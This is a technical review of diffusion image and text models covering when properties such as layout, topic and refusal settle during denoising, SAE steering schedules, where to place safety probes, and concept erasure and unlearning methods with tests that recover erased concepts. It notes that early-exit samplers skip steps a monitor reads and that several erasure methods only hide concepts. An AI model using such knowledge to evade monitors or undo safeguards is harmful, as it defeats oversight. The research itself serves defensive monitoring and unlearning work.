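
In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) looked for the stages of denoising inside the network. They trained separate SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4's activations at the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run, using 200,000 prompts. The activations came from the narrowest block of the U-Net and the nearest block on either side.

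To label the features, they ran object detectors and segmentation models on generated images. A feature received an object's name if the places where it was active overlapped enough with that object. The labels then made it possible to predict a layout from the activations alone:

1. Find the strongest features at each location.
2. Turn their object names into a word vector for that location.
3. Mark the locations whose vector is close to the vector for, say, "tree".

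This predicted the final composition surprisingly well before the first denoising step had finished, when the denoiser's estimate of the clean image still showed nothing recognisable. Chen and colleagues' probes had found an outline of the foreground by the second step of a shorter run.

Tinaz and colleagues also edited the features. To confine an object to one quarter of the image, they added its feature directions there and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added a style feature at every location. Edits early in the run could move objects. By the middle, edits could no longer change the composition but could still change the style. Near the end, they changed only small details of texture. Because the experiment used only three noise levels, it shows the order of these stages but not their exact boundaries.

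The early layout probably comes from the starting noise. The sampler that Tinaz and colleagues used normally adds no further noise, so the prompt and the starting noise together determine the whole image, and the network can predict much of the layout in one pass. A fully masked reply has no starting noise, so any differences between two replies to the same prompt arise later, as the sampler draws words.

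### Critical windows in a two-cluster example

In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) explain mathematically why a feature can settle within a short stretch of generation even though the noise level changes smoothly. They study how much noise one can add to a finished sample, and then remove with a perfect denoiser, before the restored sample loses a given feature.

Take data in two equally common clusters, A and B, which lie along one axis. Each is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at +10 for A and −10 for B. The noising formula multiplies the centres by √a_t, while each cluster's spread stays at 1. For a noisy value x_t, the probability that it came from A is

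P(A | x_t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20 · √a_t · x_t))

A perfect denoiser returns the sample to A with exactly this probability. Averaging over noisy samples that started in A gives the following results.

| √a_t | Distance between the noisy centres | Probability of returning to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

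Almost all of the change happens while √a_t is between 0.05 and 0.3, where the clusters begin to overlap. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, this is from about step 770 to step 485 of generation. Before that, the sample could still end up in either cluster, and afterwards it almost never switches.

If the clusters were ten times as far apart, √a_t would have to be ten times smaller for the same overlap. The window would lie at the very start of generation, before about step 830. Li and Chen measure time so that √a_t = e^(−time), so multiplying the distance by ten shifts the window by ln 10 ≈ 2.3 without changing its width. This is why the times in their theorems grow with the logarithm of the distance. Features that separate very different images therefore settle before finer distinctions.

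Their general result covers nested groups, such as brown cats within cats. With enough noise, images of brown cats become indistinguishable from noisy images of cats of any colour. With still more noise, they begin to overlap with noisy images of everything else. If an image of a brown cat is noised to a level between these two and then denoised, the result is still a cat, but not necessarily a brown one. This range of noise levels exists if images of cats are closer to one another than to images of other things.

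The proof requires each group to consist of well-behaved single-peaked clusters. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) removes that requirement. Its theory covers any sampler that reverses a gradual loss of information, as long as each stage of the loss depends only on the one before. The loss can come from adding noise, masking at random, or deleting words from the end of a text. Reversing that deletion generates text word by word, so the theory also covers autoregressive models. The groups can be anything, including safe and unsafe replies.

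However, their language-model experiments used autoregressive models on maths and reasoning problems, where the windows often coincided with mistakes. LLaDA's usual confidence-based sampler also departs from the theory, because it doesn't reverse random masking.

### The same test on masked text

The two-cluster example has a simple counterpart in text. Suppose that half of a model's replies to an ambiguous request are refusals, and that a refusal contains k tokens, any one of which is enough to identify it. Now mask a finished refusal at rate t and restore it with a perfect denoiser. If at least one identifying token is visible, the reply remains a refusal. If all k are masked, which happens with probability t^k, half of the restored replies are refusals. So

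P(still a refusal) = 1 − t^k / 2

| Identifying tokens | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.70 |

With one identifying token, the probability falls linearly and there is no window. With 50 such tokens, nearly all of the change happens at mask rates above 0.9, the range a sampler covers at the start of generation. A property expressed by many words should therefore settle sooner than one that depends on a single "not".

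Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, ran this kind of experiment on both images and masked text. They wanted to know whether the restored parts change independently or in groups. For text, they masked and restored 300 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia with MDLM, repeating each mask rate 50 times. They set σ_i to +1 if token i changed and to −1 if it didn't, and measured how the changes at two positions go together:

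C_ij = average of σ_i · σ_j − (average of σ_i) · (average of σ_j)

χ = Σ C_ij / Σ C_ii

The numerator sums over all pairs of positions, and the denominator sums over single positions. χ is 1 if tokens change independently and 8 if they always change in blocks of eight.

At low mask rates, only isolated words changed. As the mask rate rose, groups of neighbouring words increasingly changed together. Their typical length peaked at seven or eight tokens, at a mask rate of about 0.6, and then declined. When 7 × 7 patches of ImageNet pictures were compared before and after restoration, patches changed together most at about 0.6 to 0.7 of the full noising process, where the class of the object also tends to change.

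Sclocchi and colleagues explain the peak with an artificial grammar in which hidden symbols expand into smaller ones and finally into tokens. Changing a symbol high in the tree changes a long run of tokens at once, and the longest runs appear at the mask rate where the top symbol becomes uncertain. Correlation between neighbours is not enough to produce this peak. In simulated data with such correlation but no hierarchy, the groups that changed together kept growing all the way to full noise.

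The match between 0.6 in text and 0.6 to 0.7 in images means little, because a mask rate and a position in a noise schedule are different scales. The common shape is more informative, because it suggests that both kinds of model settle some large-scale choices within a limited range. But groups of seven or eight tokens are only about as long as a phrase, and Sclocchi and colleagues added up correlations in text only to a distance of ten tokens, so the peak doesn't show when the topic of a whole reply, or whether it is a refusal, becomes fixed.

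### When topic and sentiment form

Zhou and colleagues tracked three such properties during generation: topic (sport or business), sentiment (positive or negative reviews) and style (formal or informal). They trained SAEs on MDLM and SEDD, which have 124 million parameters each, and on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Each SAE keeps 32 features active.

To find the relevant features, they masked labelled texts at several rates and compared each feature's average activation in the two classes. They divided the difference by the feature's typical standard deviation and, for each class and layer, kept up to 50 features with the largest results. They then recorded the features at every step as the models generated text, and used only the texts in which a separate classifier clearly detected the property.

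Their measure of commitment is growth in activation. They divide the run into blocks of denoising steps and compute

g_b = max(0, average activation at the end of block b − average activation at its start)

f_b = g_b / Σ g

If the average activation starts at 0 and is 6, 8, 7 and 10 after each of four blocks, the growth per block is 6, 2, 0 and 3, with the drop from 8 to 7 counted as 0. The first block therefore accounts for 6/11, or 55%, of the total growth. The commitment time for p% is the point in the run by which p% of the total growth has occurred.

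On MDLM's deepest layer, topic reached half its growth by step 22, about 2% of the run, while sentiment took until step 232, or 23%. This fits the example with identifying tokens, since a sports report contains many words about sport but its sentiment may depend on a few. Zhou and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The first of the run's eight blocks contained 71% of the growth for topic in MDLM and 75% in SEDD.

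In LLaDA, by contrast, the first block contained about 72% of the growth for sentiment but only 27 to 35% for topic and style. Dream differed even more, with no growth at any layer in the first six blocks and all of it in the last two. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited this from the autoregressive model it was converted from. That is plausible, but Dream is the only converted model they tested, and the models also ran with different numbers of steps and different prompts.

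The measure sets decreases to zero, so a property that forms and then fades counts the same as one that lasts. The output may also still change after a feature has grown. MDLM and SEDD generated text without a prompt, while LLaDA and Dream continued neutral openings such as "I think this is". In a chat, the request largely determines the topic before the first step, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of when a reply to a harmful request turns harmful.

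### Steering on a timetable

Zhou and colleagues used these profiles to decide when to steer. Their adaptive schedule multiplies the steering strength in block b by f_b divided by the largest f_b. If the first of eight blocks accounts for 71% of the growth and the other seven share the rest equally, steering runs at full strength in the first block and at about 6% of full strength in each later block.

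A theorem gives the reasoning behind this. Let α_t be the steering strength at step t, s_t the effect on the property per unit of strength, and c_t a measure of how easily steering damages the text at that step. For small edits, the total effect and the total damage are

effect = Σ α_t · s_t, damage = ½ Σ c_t · α_t²

Damage grows with the square of the strength, so it pays to spread the steering out, but more of it should go where the effect is large and the damage small. The best schedule sets α_t in proportion to s_t / c_t. If the total damage may not exceed B, this schedule achieves an effect of √(2B · Σ s_t² / c_t), while equal strength at every step achieves √(2B / Σ c_t) · Σ s_t. The squared ratio of the two is

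ρ² = (Σ s_t² / c_t) · (Σ c_t) / (Σ s_t)²

ρ equals 1 if s_t / c_t is the same at every step and is larger otherwise. In the example with 71% in the first block, if damage per unit is equal everywhere, ρ² is 8 × (0.71² + 7 × 0.041²) ≈ 4.1, so the adaptive schedule would have about twice the effect for the same damage.

In practice, nobody knows s_t or c_t. Zhou and colleagues use growth in activation as a stand-in for s_t and assume that c_t varies slowly, so the theorem motivates their schedule but doesn't guarantee that it is the best.

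They compared the schedules on seven tasks, three with a single target property and four with combinations. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the highest classifier confidence in the target property, subject to limits on text quality. The table gives averages over the three single-property tasks. Each cell shows the classifier's confidence in per cent, followed by a language model's fluency rating from 1 to 5.

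| Model | No steering | SAE, uniform | SAE, adaptive | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34, 2.32 | 90, 2.06 | 89, 2.15 | 70, 1.34 |
| SEDD | 33, 2.23 | 98, 2.00 | 89, 2.17 | 97, 2.12 |
| LLaDA | 35, 3.56 | 95, 2.56 | 85, 2.97 | 53, 3.41 |
| Dream | 31, 3.75 | 99.5, 2.05 | 99, 2.21 | 95.5, 2.96 |

Adaptive steering helped most clearly on MDLM, where perplexity fell from 86 to 60 while control stayed almost the same. On SEDD and LLaDA, fluency also improved, but confidence dropped by about ten points, so part of the improvement reflects weaker steering. Comparisons at equal confidence avoid this problem, and the adaptive schedule gave better text in 82% of them. At equal text quality, it gave higher confidence in only 47% of comparisons, so its advantage is that it damages the text less, rather than that it strengthens control.

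Zhou and colleagues also report that, at the same strength setting, the adaptive schedule did at least as well on quality in 97.5% of cases. This is weak evidence because the schedule can only reduce the strength, so it intervenes less overall. A cruder schedule that steers at a constant strength only during the main period of growth achieved part of the gain.

The theorem also predicts that properties with more concentrated growth benefit more. Within each of MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, the three properties came out in the predicted order. A single model would match that order by chance one time in six, but all three models doing so by chance is much less likely. In Dream, all three properties form at nearly the same time, so there was little to predict. All four conditions in which adaptive steering failed to improve on the next-best SAE method were also in Dream. When Zhou and colleagues steered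 several properties at once in Dream, the adaptive schedule lowered average fluency from 1.69 to 1.34.

The last column adds the comparison with simple directions that Wang and colleagues' experiments lacked. A difference of means worked poorly on LLaDA and badly damaged MDLM's text. On SEDD it gave as much control as uniform SAE steering and better fluency, and on Dream it gave slightly less control but far better fluency. Whether a sparse autoencoder is worth training for steering therefore depends on the model.

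### Refusals, answers and errors

None of the properties Zhou and colleagues studied concerns safety. The closest evidence is that LLaDA's refusal direction has most of its influence early in the run. Shnaidman and colleagues also found that this influence is concentrated in the first block of the reply. These findings suggest that whether LLaDA refuses is largely settled early, and that a monitor that starts halfway through the run would miss the period when the direction matters most.

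Answers to questions can settle early too, but the evidence depends heavily on how the sampler works. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded LLaDA's top guess at every position, including those still masked, while it solved school arithmetic problems. The table gives the share of problems for which the guesses had matched the correct answer at least once by a given point.

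| Remasking | By 25% of steps | By 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| Low-confidence | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Low-confidence, with "Answer:" added | 59.7% | 75.8% |

Every row uses the same weights. The large difference between the first two rows comes partly from the block size as well as the remasking rule. With random remasking, the model filled all 256 positions as one block, while with low-confidence remasking it filled blocks of 32 from left to right, so an answer at the end of the reply couldn't be filled in until most of the reasoning was. Adding "Answer:" marks where the answer will appear, which makes the model's early guesses there much more useful.

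The study counts only problems that the model eventually solved, and it records the first match even if the guess later changes. Suppose the top guess in a ten-step run is 12, 18, 12, 12 and then 18 for the remaining steps. The first match with the final answer is at step 2, but the answer settles at step 5. *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (2026) uses the later point, from which the guess always equals the model's own final answer. This definition is better for safety work because it doesn't require a correct answer, so it also applies to false statements and refusals.

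Li, Zhou and colleagues use early convergence to shorten sampling in a sampler called Prophet. At each step, it computes the gap between the two highest token scores, averaged over the answer's positions. Once the gap exceeds a threshold, which is strict at first and looser later, the sampler fills in all remaining tokens in one step. This cuts the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4, but also removes the later steps at which a monitor might have read the hidden states.

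A model may settle on an answer early in one run and still give a different answer in the next. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) generates 20 replies for each of 1,600 model-question pairs, using base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream, and compares how quickly single runs converge with how much the final answers vary across runs. Safety studies need to make the same distinction, because a model that refuses in 12 of 20 runs may settle early in all 20.

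Early denoising steps are a poor place to look for errors in a text. In *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) masked Chinese-to-English machine translations at three masking rates and ran them through LLaDA. They averaged the hidden states at the masked positions and trained probes to predict whether human annotators had found a major error in the segment. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random segment with a major error above a random segment without one, so 0.5 is chance.

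| Probe | Mask rate 0.1 | Mask rate 0.5 | Mask rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.659 | 0.652 | 0.523 |
| Small neural network | 0.737 | 0.691 | 0.568 |

The linear probe performed almost as well at a mask rate of 0.5 as at 0.1, but was close to chance at 0.9. Missing evidence could explain this drop, since random masking hides all of a three-token error only 12.5% of the time at a mask rate of 0.5 but 73% of the time at 0.9. A more flexible probe did better at every rate, but the rates ranked in the same order, so the linear probe's weakness doesn't fully explain the decline.

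Liu and colleagues describe this as a small sanity check, and even the best score is modest. The translations also came from other systems, so the experiment doesn't show when LLaDA's own errors become readable during generation. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that errors in a reply are readable in the first step, as layout is in images, because the words that contain an error may not yet be in the text or in the model's predictions.

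### How to schedule a probe

The right denoising step to start probing depends on whether the evidence is in the prompt or the reply. A probe for harmful requests can run while the reply is still fully masked, because it needs only the prompt. A probe for false statements needs lower mask rates, when more of the claim is visible. Refusal falls in between, because it depends on the prompt but the model may still refuse or comply.

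Until someone has measured a model's profile, placing readings densely at both ends of the run is a safer default than spacing them evenly. In a 1,024-step run of MDLM, eight equal intervals put the first reading after the start at step 128, but topic has half formed by step 22. Taking readings only near the start would miss the growth of Dream's features in the last quarter. For a 256-step run, the readings could be at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 192, 224, 240, 248, 252, 254 and 255. If the sampler fills the reply in blocks, each block begins fully masked and needs its own early readings, with the most in the first block.

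A single probe for all these steps would receive very different inputs. Researchers should train it on partly filled replies from the sampler they intend to monitor and report accuracy separately for each mask rate. If accuracy drops sharply at some rates, separate probes for a few ranges may work better. Researchers should also run a classifier on the visible words alone, because the probe gives early warning only where it outperforms that classifier.

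Interpreting the readings also requires a measure of when the output settles. The simplest method is to save the partly filled reply at each chosen step, restart generation from it 20 times, and count how often the property comes out the same. If 11 of 20 restarts end in refusal, the outcome is still undecided, but if all 20 do, it is probably settled. The restarts have to draw words at random, since a sampler that always takes the top guess would produce the same reply every time. Restarting from a saved reply suits text better than masking a finished one at random, because it keeps the order in which the real sampler reveals words. If a probe detects refusal at step 4 but the restarts don't all give the same result until step 40, the probe has detected a tendency that could still reverse.

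These measurements need repeating for each model. Dream and LLaDA are similar in size and both fill in masks, yet their features grow at opposite ends of the run. The order in which properties form can also differ, since topic formed early in MDLM but more gradually than sentiment in LLaDA. Liu and colleagues repeatedly masked and restored translations to see which words the models would revise. Revisions pointed to major errors most reliably at a mask rate of 0.5 in LLaDA and 0.7 in Dream, and were less reliable in Dream at every mask rate.

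The steps at which a model settles its answer may change even when the weights stay the same. Switching the remasking rule and block length, or adding one word to the template, moved LLaDA's answers from the second half of the run to the first. A developer who speeds up the sampler after a safety test has changed the schedule the test relied on, and should rerun the restarts before trusting the old probe positions.

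## Erasing concepts and unlearning facts

Steering changes a model's behaviour only while someone applies it. A developer who releases a model's weights needs a change that stays in the model, because users can switch off anything added at generation time. Image researchers have developed many concept erasure methods for this purpose. The best known compares the denoiser's predictions with and without the prompt, and researchers can make the same comparison in masked text models.

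### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start from the distribution they want the edited model to have. Let P(x) be the original probability of an image x, and P(c | x) the probability that x shows the unwanted concept c. The new model should follow

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

so images that clearly show c become rarer, and η sets how strongly. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) = P(x | c) · P(c) / P(x). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

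log P_new(x) = log P(x) − η · [log P(x | c) − log P(x)] + constant

The noise a denoiser predicts is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image, so the same combination works for noise predictions:

target = e*(x_t) − η · [e*(x_t, c) − e*(x_t)]

Here e* is a frozen copy of the original denoiser, and the bracketed term is the prompt's effect on the prediction. If the prediction for one pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the prompt's effect is 0.3, so with η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) subtracts a multiple of this effect, whereas classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of it.

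Training requires only the name of the concept c, with no images. The model being edited generates a partly denoised picture of c, and the frozen copy processes that picture with and without the prompt. The model being edited then learns to output the target when it receives the prompt. Training takes 1,000 updates.

The derivation also shows that using the erased model with guidance amplifies the push away from the erased concept. Suppose training succeeds exactly and leaves the unprompted prediction unchanged. With η = 1 and a common guidance scale of 7.5, a request for Van Gogh pushes the image away from Van Gogh with 7.5 times the prompt's original effect. The unchanged unprompted prediction can still produce such paintings.

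The reach of the erasure depends on which weights change. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and barely affects other artists. ESD-u tunes the other layers and weakens the style everywhere, including in pictures by other artists. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that produce nudity don't mention it.

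The alternative to erasing a concept was retraining on filtered data, which takes a lot of compute and removes the concept only partly. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a filtered dataset took 150,000 GPU-hours, and the model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a set of 4,703 risky prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues described ESD as permanent removal that users could not circumvent even with access to the weights, but later tests contradict this.

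### Closed-form edits and feature removal

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, avoid training altogether. Their method, UCE, changes the matrices that turn prompt embeddings into the keys and values of cross-attention. For each such matrix W, it minimises

Σ ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum covers the concepts to edit, with embeddings c_i and new outputs v_i. The second covers concepts to preserve. To erase an artist, v_i is the old output for "art". For nudity, it is the old output for an empty prompt. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best W directly:

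W = (Σ v_i c_iᵀ + Σ W_old c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ c_i c_iᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

A two-number example shows the appeal and the weakness. Let W_old = (3, 1), let the unwanted style have the embedding (1, 0), and let a style to preserve have the embedding (0, 1). Their outputs are 3 and 1. If the new output for the unwanted style should be 2, the solution is W = (2, 1), which gives exactly that output and keeps the preserved style's output at 1. But the edit also lowers the output for an unlisted third style, with the embedding (0.8, 0.6), from 3.0 to 2.2.

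The edit takes less than a minute. UCE can erase about 100 artists at once with little damage, raising the FID score from 14.5 to 15.1, but erasing 500 artists raises it to 72.4.

UCE is harder than ESD to transfer to text. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. LLaDA has linear projections but no separate cross-attention, so prompt and reply tokens pass through the same matrices. An edit meant for the prompt would therefore also change how the model processes the reply. A text version would also need to list many hidden states for each fact, because a name's hidden state changes with the surrounding words and masks.

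SAE features offer a third approach. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, train one sparse autoencoder on a cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using activations from all 50 denoising steps, and another on a second block. One handles objects and the other styles. They score feature i for concept c at step t by

score = (share of total activation on images of c) − (share of total activation on other images)

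During generation, the method multiplies the highest-scoring features, about two per object, by a negative number wherever they are more active than average.

On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, SAeUron's average score for removal and retention was 98% on styles, compared with 91% for ESD and 69% for UCE. On objects it was 84%, below SalUn's 94%. SalUn fine-tunes only the weights most relevant to the concept. SAeUron also lost little accuracy when an attacker optimised the start of the prompt. Cassano and colleagues note that an earlier SAE method, which edits only the text encoder, can fail against attacks that exploit deeper representations.

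SAeUron leaves the original weights unchanged, however, so they still contain everything the model learned about the concept. This may be acceptable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it offers no protection once someone else has the weights, because they can remove the autoencoder.

### Hidden or removed

A model that no longer draws a church when asked for one may have lost the concept or may only avoid it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, 2025) tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles to tell these cases apart. They searched for inputs that bring the concept back, had the edited models complete images, and added extra noise during generation.

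The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. In the completion test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the image. The last column shows the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Plain prompt | Optimised input | Completed image | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
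| UCE | 4 | 71 | 62 | 75 |
| ESD-x | 4 | 66 | 55 | 71 |
| ESD-u | 1 | 32 | 37 | 70 |
| RECE | 4 | 58 | 45 | 72 |
| STEREO | 0 | 6 | 21 | 53 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 52 |

RECE extends UCE by also removing embeddings that would regenerate the concept. STEREO trains against prompts found by an adversarial search, and gradient ascent directly lowers the likelihood of the concept's images. All six methods look successful when tested with the plain prompt alone. The other tests show that UCE and ESD-x mostly hide the concept, as the guidance calculation above would suggest for ESD-x. The two methods that best resist these tests also do the most damage to unrelated concepts.

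The completion test is hard to interpret because ten steps of the original model may already determine much of the image. The gradient ascent model is a useful control because it received the same unfinished images and restored the concept only 3% of the time, so the images alone don't explain the 62% for UCE. But gradient ascent also weakened the model in general, which may have lowered its score.

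Even ordinary randomness during sampling can bring an erased concept back. With a deterministic sampler, the ESD and UCE models produced the erased concepts close to 0% of the time. This rose to between 14% and 21% with standard added noise, and to between 22% and 31% with more noise. Lu and colleagues kept the best of several images in the high-noise test, so selection may explain part of the second increase. A safety test that uses only one sampler can therefore miss knowledge that another sampler would reveal.

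Later training can also bring back an erased concept. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) defines erasure persistence as the ability to keep a concept suppressed after someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose, and points out that most methods do little to address it. This matters especially for open models, which users routinely fine-tune.

### What erasure costs related concepts

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can avoid the trade-off between thorough erasure and preservation, because related concepts overlap inside the network. They define a concept's region as the set of activations, at one layer and step, of prompts that make the model draw it. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target's region, slightly enlarged, that also belongs to other concepts. If robust erasure has to move every activation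 in the target's region by at least Δ, then

average movement of other concepts' activations ≥ κ · Δ

With Δ = 10, the average movement must be at least 9 for a concept with κ = 0.9 and at least 3 for one with κ = 0.3.

The proof depends mainly on the assumption about Δ, which covers every activation in the region, including those from prompts for neighbouring concepts, but only in a single layer. An edit in a later layer might separate horses from donkeys without moving the measured activations much. The bound also applies to activations, and a small movement in them may not be visible in an image. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem.

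Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on the concepts horse, dog, cat, bear and castle. Their prompts named the target, implied it (such as "a jockey at the racetrack"), or named a neighbouring concept such as a donkey. No method suppressed the named target more than 90% of the time while keeping more than 80% of the original performance on neighbours. STEREO suppressed the target 99.8% of the time but kept only 18% of the performance on neighbours, while UCE suppressed it 81% of the time and kept 89%. SAeUron resists optimised prompts, but it still drew the target for 28% of the indirect prompts, compared with 59% for the unedited model. Indirect prompts pose a different challenge from adversarial strings because they bring in the concept through ordinary context.

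Erasure damaged neighbouring concepts more when estimated entanglement (κ) was higher. STEREO kept 32% of performance on neighbouring concepts when erasing castle (κ about 0.27) and 2% when erasing dog (κ 0.89). Across five other targets, with κ from 0.37 to 0.83, however, the average retained over four methods fell only from 65% to 59%. The estimate also depends on the denoising step at which it is measured: κ for castle is 0.27 at step 25 of 50 but 0.77 at step 10. A text version should therefore compare several mask rates before treating two facts as separable.

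Repeated erasure requests do more damage to concepts that should be kept. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies the removal of combinations, such as one object in one style, where the object and the style should each survive separately. After six sequential requests, ESD and UCE had removed every target combination, but accuracy on the same object in permitted styles had fallen to 12% and 22% respectively. The paper's own method uses features from the U-Net's bottleneck to keep permitted versions of the object together and push forbidden ones away. It removed 91% of the forbidden versions and preserved 84% of the permitted ones. A fact in a language model is also a combination, so unlearning that an author was born in Taipei should leave the model's other information about Taipei and the author intact.

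One response is to remove only part of the prompt's effect. *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) represents a concept as ESD does, by subtracting the unprompted prediction from the prompted one. It trains a small network to split this difference into four components, according to whether each changes with the starting noise and whether it changes with the prompt embedding. Fine-tuning then alters the component that changes with the prompt but not with the noise. In the paper's comparison, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 9% of CoreUnlearn's images, compared with 15% for ESD and 2% for UCE. Accuracy on other objects was 88% for CoreUnlearn, 84% for ESD, 77% for UCE and 90.5% for the unedited model.

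*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski et al., 2026) instead limits the edit's effects elsewhere. It finds the main directions along which the target's activations vary and the range those activations occupy. A penalty bounds how much the layer's output can change just outside that range. The penalty needs only a linear layer, not cross-attention, so it could be added to unlearning in LLaDA. Among image methods without adversarial training, *BARRIER* resisted recovery best in two of three attacks.

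### Masked Diffusion Unlearning

Lee and colleagues developed Masked Diffusion Unlearning (MDU) for text models such as LLaDA and Dream. They reason that fine-tuning on a prompt and its reply makes a model's predictions with the prompt diverge from its predictions without it, so unlearning should undo this divergence. For example, before a model learns a fictional author's birthplace, asking about it has little effect on which city the model predicts. Afterwards, the question makes one city very likely.

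Let x be the prompt, m a row of masks in its place, and y_t the partly masked reply. For each hidden position, the target is

q(token) = p_0(token | m, y_t)^τ / Z

where p_0 is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, τ lies between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token | x, y_t) · log [p(token | x, y_t) / q(token)]

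averaged over the hidden positions. Because p comes first, the loss gives most weight to tokens that the model currently considers likely, which at the crucial position means the memorised answer. Each update draws a random mask rate, so the model unlearns at many stages of completion.

Suppose only three words can fill a position, and the unprompted prediction is (0.20, 0.50, 0.30). With τ = 0.5, each probability becomes its square root, giving 0.447, 0.707 and 0.548. Dividing these by their sum, 1.702, gives (0.26, 0.42, 0.32). The table compares this with other targets, assuming that the first word is the memorised answer and that the prompted prediction is (0.90, 0.06, 0.04).

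| Target | Memorised word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDU, τ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| MDU, τ = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| MDU, τ = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| ESD formula applied to tokens, η = 1 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Remove the word, keep the other proportions | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The ESD row applies the image formula to log-probabilities, so each entry is proportional to (unprompted)² / prompted. This makes the memorised word much less likely than it would be without any prompt. With τ = 1, MDU's target is the unprompted prediction itself, which is the same as ESD with η = 0. *All but One* (2023) describes the image method Safe self-Distillation Diffusion as also mapping the erased concept to the empty prompt. Lowering τ flattens MDU's target until every token is equally likely, and doesn't move it towards ESD's.

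In the three-word example, flattening raises the probability of the memorised word. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, flattening gives each word a probability of only 0.00002, so τ = 0 suppresses the memorised word along with every other word that would fit.

ESD's target also has a privacy problem in text. If a model gives a name a probability of 0.01 where an ordinary guess would give it 0.20, the unusually low probability suggests that the name is the secret. The unprompted target avoids this, at least if training reaches it. Negative guidance can still work on discrete tokens. *Obliviate* (2026) uses it to erase concepts from autoregressive image generators, and finds that a larger η generally erases more but lowers image quality, and that the best value differs for each model.

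The last row follows the reasoning of George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*. They criticise common erasure methods for not specifying which distribution the model should end up with, and choose the one closest to the original that sufficiently suppresses the concept:

p_new(x | prompt) ∝ p_old(x | prompt) · exp(−β · E(x))

E(x) measures how strongly the image x shows the concept, and β sets the penalty. Images without the concept keep their relative probabilities. MDU specifies an endpoint, but it discards everything the prompt contributed, including harmless information.

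### Results on TOFU and RWKU

Lee and colleagues tested MDU on two benchmarks. One of them, TOFU, contains questions about 200 invented authors. The researchers trained LLaDA and Dream on all 200, then tried to make the models forget 20 while training on retained authors to preserve knowledge of the rest. The table shows ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer a reply reproduces in the same order. A good method scores low on forgotten authors and high on retained ones.

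| Method | LLaDA, forgotten | LLaDA, retained | Dream, forgotten | Dream, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.348 | 0.361 | 0.456 | 0.487 |
| NPO | 0.372 | 0.726 | 0.361 | 0.742 |
| SimNPO | 0.485 | 0.804 | 0.297 | 0.853 |
| WGA | 0.122 | 0.696 | 0.370 | 0.821 |
| DPO | 0.479 | 0.796 | 0.517 | 0.852 |
| MDU, τ = 0 | 0.069 | 0.868 | 0.191 | 0.904 |
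| MDU, τ = 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.853 | 0.158 | 0.931 |
| MDU, τ = 1 | 0.034 | 0.511 | 0.199 | 0.903 |

The baselines are methods developed for autoregressive models, adapted by replacing the usual likelihood with the masked training loss. NPO, SimNPO and WGA are more controlled forms of gradient ascent, and DPO trains the model to prefer an invented answer to the true one. On LLaDA, MDU with τ = 0 forgot more than any baseline and left the retained score almost unchanged. Gradient ascent and NPO kept moving the model away from its original predictions as training continued, while MDU settled near its target.

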